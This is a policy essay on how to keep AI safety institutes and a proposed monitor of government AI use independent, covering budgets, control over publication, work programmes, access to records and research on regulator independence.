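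The threat to the Government Accountability Office's budget came from the legislature rather than the executive. Because the office belongs to Congress, the president has no say over its budget request. During 2025 it found that the administration had illegally withheld several sums that Congress had appropriated. That summer the House Appropriations Committee, led by the president's party, proposed to cut the office's funding from about $812 million to $415 million and to stop it from suing over withheld funds without Congress's approval. The Senate's appropriators, led by the same party, wanted to keep its funding unchanged, and the final act in November did so. The office kept its money because the two chambers disagreed, a check that would be missing in a parliament where one party controls every stage of the budget.

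The Intelligence and Security Committee is weaker than its legal powers suggest. In 2025 its chair, Lord Beamish, warned that it might have to stop work without an emergency increase in resources. He also objected that its staff and money came through the Cabinet Office, which the committee helps to oversee. The AI Security Institute would have the same difficulty if it monitored government AI, and it lacks the committee's standing in Parliament.

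American inspectors general have a modest protection that would be easy to copy. The president's budget must show what each inspector general requested beside what the president proposes, and the inspector general can tell Congress if the proposed amount is too small to do the job. This does not prevent a hostile proposal, but it lets Congress see the gap and decide whether to close it. For fiscal 2027, for example, the administration asked for 13 per cent more for the Justice Department and almost 30 per cent less for its inspector general, according to the Congressional Research Service.

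A monitor's budget could also grow with the activity it watches. The 2026 appropriation act orders the US patent office to transfer $2.45 million to the Commerce Department's inspector general to pay for its own audits. A legislature could apply the same idea to AI by requiring every department that buys AI systems to pass a small fixed percentage of the price to the monitor. Departments would have some incentive to label these purchases as ordinary software, so the monitor would need the power to check the contracts. The law would still need to set a minimum sum for years when spending fell.

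## Who decides what is published

A government can keep an institute's findings from the public without replacing its head or cutting its budget. None of the six institutes has a right to publish, so each publishes only what its government allows. In 2026 the American government used that control to stop reports, and the British prime minister used it to release a letter.

### The American halt

In June 2026, Trump administration officials told the US centre to stop publishing its assessments of AI models, according to unnamed sources in *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal article republished by Hindustan Times. One of the officials was Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, who works in the White House, not the Commerce Department. The halt was to last while the administration carried out an executive order on AI security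 that Trump had signed on 2 June. The centre continued to test models and work with other agencies.

The government had already removed the announcement of the centre's May agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* reported that the page was gone by 11 May, six days after it appeared. The Journal's sources said the White House had ordered the deletion.

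The halt was not complete. The centre finished its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a study of a Chinese model, on 8 July and released it on 17 July. On 23 July it published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), written with the British institute about another Chinese model, and it updated that page on 12 August. No later assessment seems to have appeared. On 24 November the GLM-5.2 study was still the only news item on the centre's page at NIST.

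Both July reports concern Chinese systems, and the second reflected well on American ones. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the most capable American models reached step 28.5. The administration may have exempted foreign models from the halt or relaxed it for a few weeks, but no public document shows which. If it exempted foreign models, officials were choosing which findings to release based on the developer's nationality.

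The halt also coincided with a Commerce Department order that outsiders had good reason to check. On 12 June the department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, citing an undisclosed security concern. Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality, so it had to switch both models off worldwide. According to Transformer, the centre seems to have tested the technology days earlier, but the public could not compare the centre's results with the department's reasons.

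Congress asked about the halt before August, the date the Associated Press gives. In a letter to Cairncross and the president's science adviser on 26 June, Republican senator Ted Budd agreed that the government had to protect critical systems, but asked them to let the centre publish "to the extent possible" (Budd, 2026). Five Democrats asked in a letter of 3 August how the government decides to restrict a model and what part the centre plays, but did not mention the blocked reports (U.S. Senate, 2026). Ro Khanna asked in a letter of 13 August why the government had blocked the reports, and set a deadline of 1 September.

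No reply to any of the three letters appears to be public. A letter from an individual member of Congress does not oblige a department to answer. In October the senior Democrat on the House science committee was still demanding overdue answers to her own requests from the commerce secretary, according to House Science Committee Democrats' *Lofgren Requests Answers to Outstanding Oversight Requests* (2026). A lawsuit has had little more success. In September the White House cyber office agreed to give a non-profit group, the Protect Democracy Project, documents about the office's AI testing framework, but it then declined to release the key ones, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

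Khanna also noticed that the key findings on GLM-5.2 cover capabilities, safeguards and security, but not propaganda. Trump's AI Action Plan directed the centre to test Chinese models for Communist Party talking points and to publish the results "as appropriate". NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, from 2025, reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading party narratives as American ones. Readers can notice the omission in the new report only by comparing it with an old one. The centre may have skipped the test, or officials may have removed the result.

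One of the centre's partners could still publish joint work while the government's own testers had apparently stopped publishing. In October 2026 the company Scale AI released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions developed with the centre, along with results for about 30 models, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

### The British letter

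On 29 November 2026 the British institute's two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to Andy Burnham, the prime minister. The institute published their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) the next day at Burnham's request.

The directors wrote in the letter that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable evidence they will be adequate for much more capable systems. They believed, while "highly uncertain", that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. Burnham read that conclusion to a committee of MPs, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

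Publishing the letter was a good outcome, but a prime minister who preferred calm could have withheld it. Burnham was announcing a plan for an international agreement on AI under Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies, and a warning from his own experts helped him make the case. If they had written that his plan would not work, he would have been free to keep the letter private.

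A letter that the prime minister wanted made public was published within a day, but Parliament's request to the institute went much more slowly. A House of Commons committee asked in July to meet the institute for an inquiry into AI and the workforce. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, complained in September that nobody had confirmed the request for almost two months, and that the institute had then offered a date in the parliamentary recess. Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, called this "not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament". The cause may only have been poor scheduling during a reorganisation.

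### How findings get clearance now

The Civil Service Code forbids the British institute's staff from disclosing official information without authority, and the Official Secrets Act 1989 makes some damaging disclosures a crime. The government has not said publicly who approves the institute's reports or whether ministers see drafts. If a planned report never appears, outsiders cannot tell whether the researchers lost confidence in it or a minister objected to it.

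A team inside a government department can still decide for itself when to publish. Under Britain's code for official statistics, a department's chief statistician decides when to release its figures, and ministers normally see them no more than 24 hours in advance. The government could give the AI Security Institute a similar rule without an act of Parliament, although a later government could withdraw it just as easily.

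A 2008 Commerce Department order bars officials from approving or refusing a scientist's research paper because of what it implies for policy or budgets. It is debatable whether the order covers an assessment of a commercial model, and the White House was not applying it when it intervened. The GLM-5.2 study was released nine days after it was completed. That gap is one of the few public signs of the centre's clearance process, and there is no public record of who read the study in that time.

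Developers also have a say. They often give the centre models with reduced or removed safeguards, and by May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST. It had published only a few of these even before the halt. Neither the American nor the British government appears to have published the full terms on which developers hand over such models. It would be reasonable to let a developer check a draft for trade secrets and fix a flaw before attackers learn of it, but letting it veto publication would be much worse, and outsiders don't know which the institutes have agreed to. American officials also risk prosecution if they reveal a company's trade secrets without legal authority.

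A monitor of government AI power would face the same problem, because much of its evidence would come from contracts with AI suppliers. A ministry that wanted to hide what it had bought could say it was protecting the supplier.

Officials may not need to block a report if the test results are classified. Under Trump's June order, security agencies must set up a classified process for measuring AI models' cyber capabilities, and the director of the National Security Agency decides when to share the assessments with developers and researchers. The centre's remit covers "unclassified evaluations", so if the important tests move to the classified process, their results will be secret from the start. The executive order that has governed American classification since 2009 forbids officials to classify information to hide lawbreaking or prevent embarrassment, but the official who classifies a document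 is also the first to judge whether that rule applies.

The EU's rules are at least public. Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission, and so the AI Office, to keep what it learns in its work confidential to protect interests including trade secrets, investigations, national security and classified information. The Act's list of these interests is open to additions because the words "in particular" precede it. The Act also requires some publication, such as a list of the general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. Anyone in the EU can ask the Commission for a document and challenge a refusal in court, though a challenge takes years. The Act allows more secrecy for state uses of AI, as police, migration and border authorities are to register their high-risk systems in a part of the EU database that the public cannot see.

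### Four older models

Four of the older watchdogs have publication rules that a legislature could borrow from.

| Report | Who releases it | Deadline for release | Who can cut it | Can readers see the cuts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK National Audit Office report | The auditor general, through the House of Commons | None | Nobody in government | No government cuts to show |
| US inspector general's urgent letter | The agency head, to Congress | Seven days | Nobody, but the agency head can add comments | No government cuts to show |
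| UK Investigatory Powers Commissioner's annual report | The prime minister | None | The prime minister, after consulting the commissioner | A statement says whether anything is missing |
| UK Intelligence and Security Committee report | The committee, after the prime minister has reviewed it | None | The prime minister, after consulting the committee | Yes, asterisks mark them |

The British auditor general has the most freedom to publish. The National Audit Act 1983 lets him report the results of a value-for-money study to the House of Commons without a minister's consent. Before publication, his office sends a draft to the department to agree the facts. Officials can delay the report by arguing over a figure for weeks, but they cannot forbid it.

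But a right to publish does not guarantee publication. In 1992 the National Audit Office finished a report on Al Yamamah, a huge sale of British arms to Saudi Arabia. The chair of the Public Accounts Committee agreed to keep it secret, and it is reportedly the only report the office has never published. The auditor and the committee were independent of ministers, but both accepted the argument that publication would harm the national interest.

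American inspectors general have the fastest procedure. An inspector general who finds a "particularly serious or flagrant" problem reports it to the head of the agency, who must pass the report to Congress within seven days. This report goes to Congress, not the public, but a separate rule generally requires inspectors general to post their reports online within three days of sending them to the agency if the reports contain recommendations.

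The seven-day procedure depends on an official who may be the subject of the complaint or owe his job to the person it accuses. A similar rule for intelligence whistleblowers failed for that reason in 2019. Michael Atkinson, the inspector general of the intelligence agencies, judged a complaint about Trump's dealings with Ukraine to be credible and urgent, and sent it to the acting director of national intelligence on 26 August. The Justice Department advised that the complaint fell outside the law, and the acting director did not pass it to Congress in time. Congress learned of the complaint only because Atkinson told it, and received the text on 25 September. The legal argument was not absurd, but the executive should not have settled it.

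The Investigatory Powers Commissioner sends his annual report to the prime minister, who must publish it. The prime minister may leave out anything whose publication would be "contrary to the public interest" or would harm national security, the fight against serious crime, the country's economic well-being or the work of the bodies the commissioner inspects. The first ground is broad enough to cover the rest. The prime minister must tell Parliament whether anything has been left out, but need not say how much or from where.

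The delay to the Intelligence and Security Committee's report on Russia shows the damage that can result when a government has no deadline for clearing a report. The committee sent the prime minister its final text on 17 October 2019, after the intelligence agencies had agreed the cuts, and expected an answer within ten working days. Boris Johnson's government said it needed longer. Parliament was dissolved on 6 November for an election on 12 December, and Johnson cleared the report the day after the vote. By then the committee no longer existed, and it could not publish until Parliament had appointed new members. The report came out on 21 July 2020. One of its main criticisms was that the government had not tried to find out whether Russia had interfered in the 2016 referendum on EU membership, which voters might have wanted to consider before the December election.

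### A publication clause

A legislature could combine the best parts of these rules in a clause like this one:

1. The monitor sends its final report to the departments concerned and, on the same day, gives the full version to a legislative committee whose members may see secret material.
2. Within 20 days, a department may ask for cuts on five grounds only. The passage must identify an intelligence source or method, expose a security flaw that nobody has fixed, prejudice a criminal case, identify a private person, or reveal a supplier's trade secret.
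3. The monitor answers each request by day 25. A department that disagrees has until day 30 to ask a judge to keep the passage out, and the judge has 14 days to rule.
4. On day 30 the monitor publishes the report, without the agreed cuts and any passage before the judge. An election, a vacancy or a missing reply does not change the date.
5. The monitor marks each cut where it occurs, with its length and the ground for it, and restores the passage once that ground no longer applies.
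6. Nobody may order the monitor to delay a report or take it down.

The 30-day limit has a precedent in American law, which normally gives agencies at most 30 days to comment on a draft from the Government Accountability Office and does not let the office delay a report because an agency has failed to answer. The committee receives the full version so that its members can compare it with the published one and object if the government has interpreted a ground for cutting text too broadly. Members cannot stop publication, because they might use that power as the chair of the Public Accounts Committee did in 1992.

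The sixth rule exists because published reports can later be removed from public view. The law requires the Pentagon's testing office to post its annual reports on new weapons online. In 2026 the office moved the whole collection, including reports that had been public for years, behind a login that requires a Defense Department card, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). A legislature could make this harder by requiring the monitor to deposit copies in the legislature's own library, which the executive does not control.

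The Pentagon's reason, according to an official, is that foreign adversaries could use AI to piece together the military's weaknesses from these reports. This is plausible because AI systems can combine scattered facts much faster than human analysts, and a list of grounds for withholding that is applied to one passage at a time may miss the risk. But the argument has no clear limit, because almost any fact about a government might help somebody assemble a profile. A general warning about AI should not be enough, and the judge could require the department to spell out what an adversary would learn from the combination.

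Governments will object more strongly to the judge. Ministers in Britain and the United States expect to make the final decision on national secrets, and a court may understand the risk less well than an intelligence agency does. Because a secret cannot be recalled after publication, the clause keeps a disputed passage out until the judge has ruled, even if the ruling is late. The rest of the report appears on time.

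The weakest ground for redaction is "source or method". If an intelligence agency uses an AI system to choose whom to watch, the system is a method, and the agency could ask to black out nearly every page. The monitor should therefore also write a short summary that contains no secrets and states what kind of power the agency has gained and whether the monitor thinks it lawful. The public would get little more than that and would have to rely on the committee for the rest.

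### One report, day by day

Suppose a British monitor finds that the Home Office uses an AI system to recommend whose passport to withdraw. Six officials now approve decisions that once took a team of 80, and withdrawals have tripled.

On day 0 the monitor sends the report to the Home Office and the full version to the committee. The home secretary cannot later claim that the report never arrived, and MPs from other parties already know what it contains. On day 8 the prime minister calls an election. Parliament is dissolved two days later and the committee ceases to exist, but the deadline does not change.

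On day 20 the Home Office asks for four cuts. It wants to remove the description of a flaw that lets an outsider alter a person's record, and the name of a foreign agency that supplies some of the data. It also wants to remove the number of withdrawals, saying that publishing it would "damage public confidence", and the supplier's name, which it calls a trade secret.

The monitor replies on day 25. It accepts the first two cuts, since the flaw is still open and the foreign agency is an intelligence source. It refuses to remove the number of withdrawals, because public confidence is not on the list, or the supplier's name, because a contractor's name is not a trade secret. The Home Office's lawyers see no hope of keeping the number out, but on day 29 they ask a judge to keep the name out.

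The monitor publishes on day 30, about two weeks before the vote. Readers see that withdrawals have tripled, and that three passages are blacked out. Two of these are labelled with the ground for the cut, and the third is labelled as before a judge. Ministers complain that the monitor is interfering in the election. Their complaint would have some merit if the head had chosen the date to hurt them, and the clause lets her choose when the countdown starts. Official statisticians deal with the same suspicion by announcing their release dates well in advance, and the monitor could do that too.

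On day 43 the judge rules that the supplier's name is not a trade secret, and the monitor restores it that afternoon, just before polling day. After the Home Office repairs the flaw in the summer, the monitor restores that passage too, but the name of the foreign agency stays hidden.

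## Who sets the work programme, and what government information the monitor may see

A right to publish only helps a monitor that has findings to report. A government can keep the monitor from having any by choosing what it studies or withholding the records it needs.

### A second line of command in Washington

Formally, the US centre reports to NIST and, through NIST, to the commerce secretary. In autumn 2026 two news reports described another line of command, to the White House. On 12 October CNA relayed an account that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials there. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. The commerce secretary had reportedly already invited both men to co-manage the centre. On 8 November the Associated Press said the centre's officials had been asked to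 report informally to a White House office. The administration may have scaled back the October plan, or both reports may describe the same arrangement. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre.

A White House official attributed the October plan to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. This explanation is believable. In June, some officials thought the president had ordered a new group to do work the centre was already doing, according to the Wall Street Journal article in Hindustan Times. A national security memo from the same period named security officials in its section on AI threats but left out the centre.

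The Associated Press reports that some people welcomed the move because working closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. That is a serious argument for such a small body, and the British institute's extra £120 million gives it some support.

But prominence that depends on one official can end when he leaves. Cairncross lost his job in November, and Kirsten Davies, the Defense Department's chief information officer, took over, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*. Anyone at the centre who had begun reporting to Cairncross would have had a new boss within weeks, without any change in the law. That may matter little to a body that tests companies' models, but a monitor of government AI power would have been answering to someone who had just been running technology for the armed forces, which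 the monitor would need to examine.

An informal reporting line is also hard to check. If the commerce secretary orders the centre in writing to drop a study, Congress can ask for the order, but a phone call from the White House may leave no record.

### Who approves the other five plans

The heads of the other five institutes cannot settle their work programmes alone either.

The British institute's founding paper lets it adjust its activities within its mission but does not name anyone who must approve its plan. The decision therefore rests with the ministers in charge, as Peter Kyle's changes to the remit in 2025 showed. Andy Burnham added to the institute's work in a single announcement in November 2026. According to 10 Downing Street, the institute would publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting and offer its expertise to other countries. The tasks are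 reasonable, but the institute had no legal right to tell him that other work was more urgent.

In Canada the government chooses the work, except for projects that researchers propose through CIFAR. The EU's AI Office follows DG CNECT's annual plan, which the director-general signs. In South Korea a new project most likely needs the support of both the science minister and ETRI's managers.

Japan comes closest to letting the institute's head set the work programme, because the executive director chairs the committee that assesses projects. However, the ministries' council still reviews the policy behind those projects. Companies also have some influence. According to the Japan AI Safety Institute, a working group drawn mainly from the private sector identifies what businesses need from safety testing, with subgroups on subjects such as healthcare and robotics.

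### Protection against orders from above

The simplest protection is a legal ban on instructions. EU law bars the European Data Protection Supervisor from seeking or taking instructions from anyone. In Britain, a 2011 act gives the auditor general "complete discretion" in carrying out his functions, including choosing value-for-money studies. He takes account of proposals from the Public Accounts Committee but can reject them.

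A ban on instructing a monitor of government AI power would have to bind the whole executive. A rule that bound only the commerce secretary would have left Cairncross, who worked in the White House, free to halt the US centre's reports. The ban should also cover informal requests and requests to junior staff. Ministers sometimes learn of a problem first, so they could still suggest subjects, provided they did so in writing and the monitor published the suggestion with its answer. In the United States, barring the president from instructing an executive official would probably face the same constitutional objection as a limit on dismissal, which is another reason to put an American monitor in Congress.

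A ban would not stop a head from avoiding difficult subjects of her own accord. The legislature could therefore require her to investigate whenever she has reasonable grounds to suspect a serious problem, such as a department letting an AI system take decisions the law reserves for a named official. She alone would judge whether the grounds exist, so neither a minister nor a board could block an investigation by withholding approval. If she recorded such grounds but didn't investigate, the legislature could ask her why.

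Britain's adviser on ministerial standards shows why it matters who can start an inquiry. For years the adviser could not investigate a minister unless the prime minister asked. In 2022 Boris Johnson let the adviser start inquiries, but kept a right to stop them. Keir Starmer gave up that right in November 2024. The prime minister writes the terms that give the adviser these powers, so a later prime minister could take the powers back.

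If the threshold for a duty to investigate is low, complaints could overwhelm a small body, and a government's supporters could deliberately file thousands of trivial ones. The law should therefore limit the duty to serious cases and let the body's head deal with similar complaints together.

The monitor's staff also need protection, because a minister's office may find it easier to pressure an analyst than the head. The Associated Press's two sources on the White House arrangement, both former officials, asked for anonymity to protect current staff from repercussions. American law forbids retaliation against most federal employees who refuse an order to break the law or who disclose wrongdoing through the proper channels. But an order to drop a study is normally lawful, so an employee who refuses it has little protection unless the law also bans such orders.

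Enforcement can fail too. The Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears appeals from federal employees, had no quorum from January 2017 to March 2022, and people with good cases waited years for a decision.

British law protects workers who report wrongdoing, but it excludes the staff of the intelligence agencies and withdraws protection from anyone who commits a crime by making the disclosure. A researcher who gave a newspaper secret material about a blocked study could lose her job and any legal claim over her dismissal. The monitor's founding act could solve this by naming a body to which staff may lawfully disclose such material, for example the legislative committee that receives the monitor's full reports.

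### How Britain lost sight of an American model

Even a monitor that can choose its own subjects needs information about them. The institutes get most of their information from AI developers, mostly by consent. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology acknowledged in 2023 that the British institute's research would depend on access to companies' systems, and cited the companies' pledge to provide it. In July 2025 an MP asked whether the government planned to give the institute statutory powers. According to UK Parliament records, the minister praised existing regulators in reply and did not promise such powers.

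In September 2026 the US government interfered with this access. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the British institute until American officials had tested them. Politico reported the request and a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. A senior American official said the aim was to secure US systems before partners received the models, and also gave a blunter reason: "Because they're American companies". The security concern is plausible, since a model that can find weaknesses in software is also useful to an attacker who steals it.

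Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the institute. It said the model was available only to a group of US organisations and that it was working with the American government to widen access. This suggests Anthropic was complying with the government's wishes, though it declined to comment and may have had its own reasons for caution.

The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that it had still tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. The American official described the US review as existing policy for every new frontier model. Both statements could be true if American testers had examined Astra first.

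On 12 October Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models. He said ministers had spent weeks working with the American government and the developers to keep this access, according to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*. He named only one model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The September request had concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, so his announcement does not establish that the institute ever received Mythos 5.1. Narayan was cautious about how long the arrangement would last, telling reporters that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express.

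British MPs cannot easily follow such changes. In January 2026, one MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given the institute their newest models before release. Narayan replied that the government "does not give a running commentary" on the models being tested, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

A statute could compel developers that operate in Britain to provide access, although it would be difficult to enforce against an American company under pressure from its own government. Such a statute would still do little to help a monitor of government AI power. Testing Gemini, for example, can show whether it is able to rank asylum seekers by risk, but only the government has information on whether the Home Office uses it for that, with what instructions, and whether an official ever overrules it.

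When the Frontier AI Taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in 2023, the British government gave the institute the safety research and evaluations. The department kept the job of finding new uses for AI in the public sector, and the institute gained no right to inspect the AI being introduced there.

### The records a monitor would need

**Procurement contracts** are the easiest place to begin because they show who bought what from whom. Britain publishes notices of most larger government contracts, and since February 2025 departments have generally had to publish the text of those worth more than £5 million, though they can withhold information to protect national security or commercial secrets. The US government publishes the supplier, value and a short description of most unclassified contracts, but usually not the text. When the Pentagon announced a $200 million agreement with OpenAI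 in June 2025, it said little more in its notice than that the company would build prototypes for military and administrative use.

A monitor would need the full text of a contract, since the terms of use may matter more than the price. The public learned which terms Anthropic and the Pentagon were disputing only because the two sides fell out. If they had agreed on looser terms, there might have been no public argument.

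**Registers of deployed systems** would show the monitor what departments use, including software they wrote themselves. The US has the larger public list. Agencies reported more than 1,700 uses of AI in the 2024 edition, according to FedScoop's *Trump taps Michael Kratsios, Lynne Parker for tech and science roles*. The process began with an order Trump signed in 2020. Lynne Parker, who led the committee that drafted it, said in 2023 that the quality of the entries needed to improve. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies do not have to contribute.

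Since 2024, Britain has required central departments to publish records of their algorithmic tools, with exceptions that include national security. The Public Accounts Committee found that the register had only 33 entries by January 2025. A department can ignore the requirement without breaking the law because it is government policy, not statute.

A monitor using a register also needs someone who will answer questions about it. American agencies must each have a chief AI officer, but the Trump administration no longer publishes their names. In 2025 a reporter identified 17 of roughly two dozen, according to FedScoop's *Here are the agency officials leading AI deployment under Trump*. The Justice Department declined to name its officer, and the Department of Homeland Security did not reply. Those two departments include the FBI and the immigration authorities, and a monitor would want to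 examine those agencies' use of AI early.

**Computing capacity** sets a rough limit on how much AI a government can run. A sudden increase that no known project explains would be a good reason to ask questions. Governments publicise research machines, such as Britain's Isambard-AI in Bristol, but say much less about the capacity their security services rent. In 2022 the Pentagon announced cloud contracts with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle worth up to $9 billion. That figure is a spending limit and does not show how many chips the military uses, or for what. Britain's intelligence agencies had not announced their contract with Amazon for secret cloud storage when the Financial Times reported it in 2021.

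The monitor would need its own computers to test its findings. In 2023, the British institute was promised priority access to the government's research computers. A monitor with the same arrangement could lose that priority after an awkward report.

**Military and intelligence uses** are the least visible and could concentrate power the most. Britain's freedom of information law does not apply to MI5, MI6 or GCHQ, and it lets other bodies withhold information that came from or concerns these agencies. The national security exemption in the EU's AI Act also covers systems used exclusively for military or defence purposes. In the US, a framework issued under Biden in October 2024 required agencies to list their high-impact uses of AI in national security systems every year, but did not require them to publish the lists. Agencies may no longer keep these lists, but such a record is feasible,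 and a monitor with the right clearances could read it in secret.

The information governments disclose often comes from ministers with good news to report. In his October speech, Narayan said that two pilots had used frontier AI to find and fix more than a thousand weaknesses in government systems. If accurate, that is an excellent use of the technology. A monitor would also want to know who controls the tool and whether anyone has used it on systems outside government.

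### Rights of access in law

Three of the older watchdogs can already demand much of this material.

| Watchdog | What it can demand | Limits on security grounds |
|---|---|---|
| UK National Audit Office | Documents and explanations it reasonably needs from the bodies it audits; some records held by contractors | Intelligence agencies share information under arrangements that a minister approves |
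| UK Investigatory Powers Commissioner | Any document, information or help he needs from public authorities and telecoms companies, including access to their systems | No ministerial veto, but he must avoid harming national security or endangering operations |
| US inspectors general | All records of their own department; documents from contractors, by subpoena | The heads of some departments can stop an audit or investigation |

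The Investigatory Powers Commissioner's powers are the best model for a monitor of government AI power. A right to documents would let the monitor read the contract for an AI system and the policy on its use. Access to the system itself would let it check the instructions officials gave the model, read the logs and see how often anyone rejected the model's advice. The law also gives the commissioner a panel of technical advisers, and lets people disclose information to him without breaching a duty of confidence.

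A right to ask for information is of limited use if the monitor does not know that a system exists. Public authorities must tell the commissioner about certain serious errors in their use of surveillance powers, even if he has not asked. A legislature could similarly require departments to notify the monitor before they put a powerful AI system to a new use.

The commissioner's powers cover surveillance, however, so an AI system that drafts sanctions lists or allocates police officers may fall outside them. The National Audit Office can examine all of central government, but by law it cannot question the merits of a department's policy objectives. It could report that an AI system was poor value for money, but would have more difficulty reporting that an effective system gave one minister too much power.

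American inspectors general have a broader remit inside their own departments. In January 2022, the Pentagon's inspector general published a review of how officials managed the contracts for Project Maven, which uses AI to analyse drone footage. But each inspector general oversees mainly one department, so if five departments handed similar decisions to the same small White House team, no inspector general would have a clear right to examine the whole arrangement.

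Inspectors general have also had trouble getting records. From 2010 the FBI withheld some records from the Justice Department's inspector general, including evidence from grand juries and wiretaps, arguing that other laws restricted their disclosure. The department's lawyers largely supported the FBI in 2015. Congress ended the dispute in December 2016 with an act that gives inspectors general access to all their agency's records unless another statute expressly limits an inspector general's access. A monitor's founding act should contain the same rule, because a department can nearly always find an older secrecy law to cite.

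Congress left a larger exception in place. The attorney general and the secretaries of defence, the Treasury and homeland security can each forbid an inspector general to begin or finish an audit or investigation that touches on certain sensitive matters, such as intelligence or operational plans. If this happens at the Pentagon, the inspector general must tell Congress within 30 days, and the secretary must then send Congress the reasons. This makes the power embarrassing to use, but a secretary might well still use it to block an investigation of an AI system that selects targets.

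This exception guards against a real danger, because the details of a secret operation could also leak from an auditor who collects them. But the British commissioner inspects intelligence agencies without a ministerial veto, which suggests that a government can manage the danger by controlling how a watchdog stores and publishes secrets. A monitor that is restricted in what it publishes can still discover an abuse and tell a cleared committee about it, but if a minister can refuse it access, people outside the department may never learn of the abuse.

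A government can also block access by refusing security clearances. In 2006 the Justice Department's ethics office tried to investigate the government lawyers who had approved warrantless surveillance by the National Security Agency. President George W. Bush refused its investigators the clearances they needed, and the office closed the inquiry. It reopened the case the following year, after the government granted the clearances. The head of a monitor should therefore have access by virtue of her office, as members of Congress do, and a judge should hear any dispute over clearances for her staff.

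## Whether legal guarantees work, and what independence costs

A government can ignore or get around a law that protects a watchdog. Political scientists and economists have tried to measure how much difference such laws make. The main studies concern central banks and agencies that regulate companies, not bodies that watch the government itself.

### Regulators in Western Europe

Hanretty and Koop (2012), in *Shall the law set them free?*, traced the careers of 321 chief executives at 87 regulators in 17 Western European countries. They used two indirect signs of political control, because nobody can directly observe how far an agency's head defers to ministers. One was turnover, the number of times a year an agency changes its head. The other was vulnerability, the share of changes of government that are followed by a new agency head within six months. The average vulnerability was 9 per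 cent, so agency heads usually stayed in post for at least six months after a change of government.

They compared these figures with a score from 0 to 1 for each agency's formal independence. Stronger laws went with less political control, but the effect was small. A formal score one standard deviation (0.22) higher went with vulnerability about four percentage points lower. The rule of law, meaning how far a country's officials and citizens obey its laws and courts, mattered more. An increase of one standard deviation in the rule of law, roughly the difference between Spain and the UK, went with a fall of more than six points.

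The result for formal independence is somewhat fragile. The raw correlation between formal and actual independence is only 0.03, but a link appears once Hanretty and Koop control for the rule of law and the number of veto players (the parties or institutions whose consent a government needs). The link weakens if they count new heads within nine or twelve months of a change of government instead of six, and it then falls just short of statistical significance even at a lenient threshold.

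In their examples of how heads lose office, clear dismissals were rare, and resignations under political pressure were more common. By far the largest group of political replacements were heads whom the government declined to reappoint when their terms ended. That supports the case for a single, non-renewable term.

Maggetti (2007), in *De facto independence after delegation*, measured actual independence more directly, using indicators such as how often people moved between politics and the agency, how often the two sides were in contact, and how much politicians influenced the agency's budget and decisions. Gilardi and Maggetti (2010), in *The independence of regulatory authorities*, report that formal independence explained about 5 per cent of the variation in 16 regulators' actual independence from politicians. Sweden's financial regulator had strong guarantees but little independence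 in practice, while Germany's had weak guarantees but considerable independence. Maggetti concluded that formal independence is neither necessary nor sufficient for actual independence. This conclusion is well supported, but with only 16 cases he could easily have missed a modest effect like the one Hanretty and Koop found.

Strong guarantees can also give a government more reason to fill a post with an ally. In *The Politicization of Regulatory Agencies*, Ennser-Jedenastik (2016) examined about 700 senior appointments at more than 100 agencies in 16 Western European countries between 1996 and 2013. He recorded whether each appointee had ties to a governing party, such as having held office for it or worked for one of its politicians. The estimated chance that a post went to a government ally rose from 3 per cent at the lowest level of formal independence in his data to between 26 and 28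 per cent at the highest. He argues that politicians who can no longer give an agency orders try to appoint someone who will act as they want without being told.

This finding complicates Hanretty and Koop's, because a loyal ally who stays in office for ten years lowers turnover and so makes the agency look independent. But the two results are compatible, because a law can both stop a new government from removing its predecessor's appointee and give every government a reason to appoint its allies. Protection against dismissal without a shared appointment procedure may therefore keep a political ally in office.

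Rangoni and Thatcher (2022), in *National de-delegation in multi-level settings*, found that European politicians who had given regulators wide powers over markets such as energy and communications later politicised those agencies. *Who's behind the wheel?*, a study of 12 internet regulators, argues that their autonomy from companies depends on formal rules together with the complexity of the subject, media attention and the agency's age.

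### Central banks and their governors

Research on central banks is older and shows an even wider gap between law and practice. A government that controls its central bank can make it print money to cover public spending, which tends to cause inflation. *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti, 1992) scored the laws of central banks in up to 72 countries between 1950 and 1989 on 16 features, including the governor's term and limits on lending to the government. It also counted how often governors changed.

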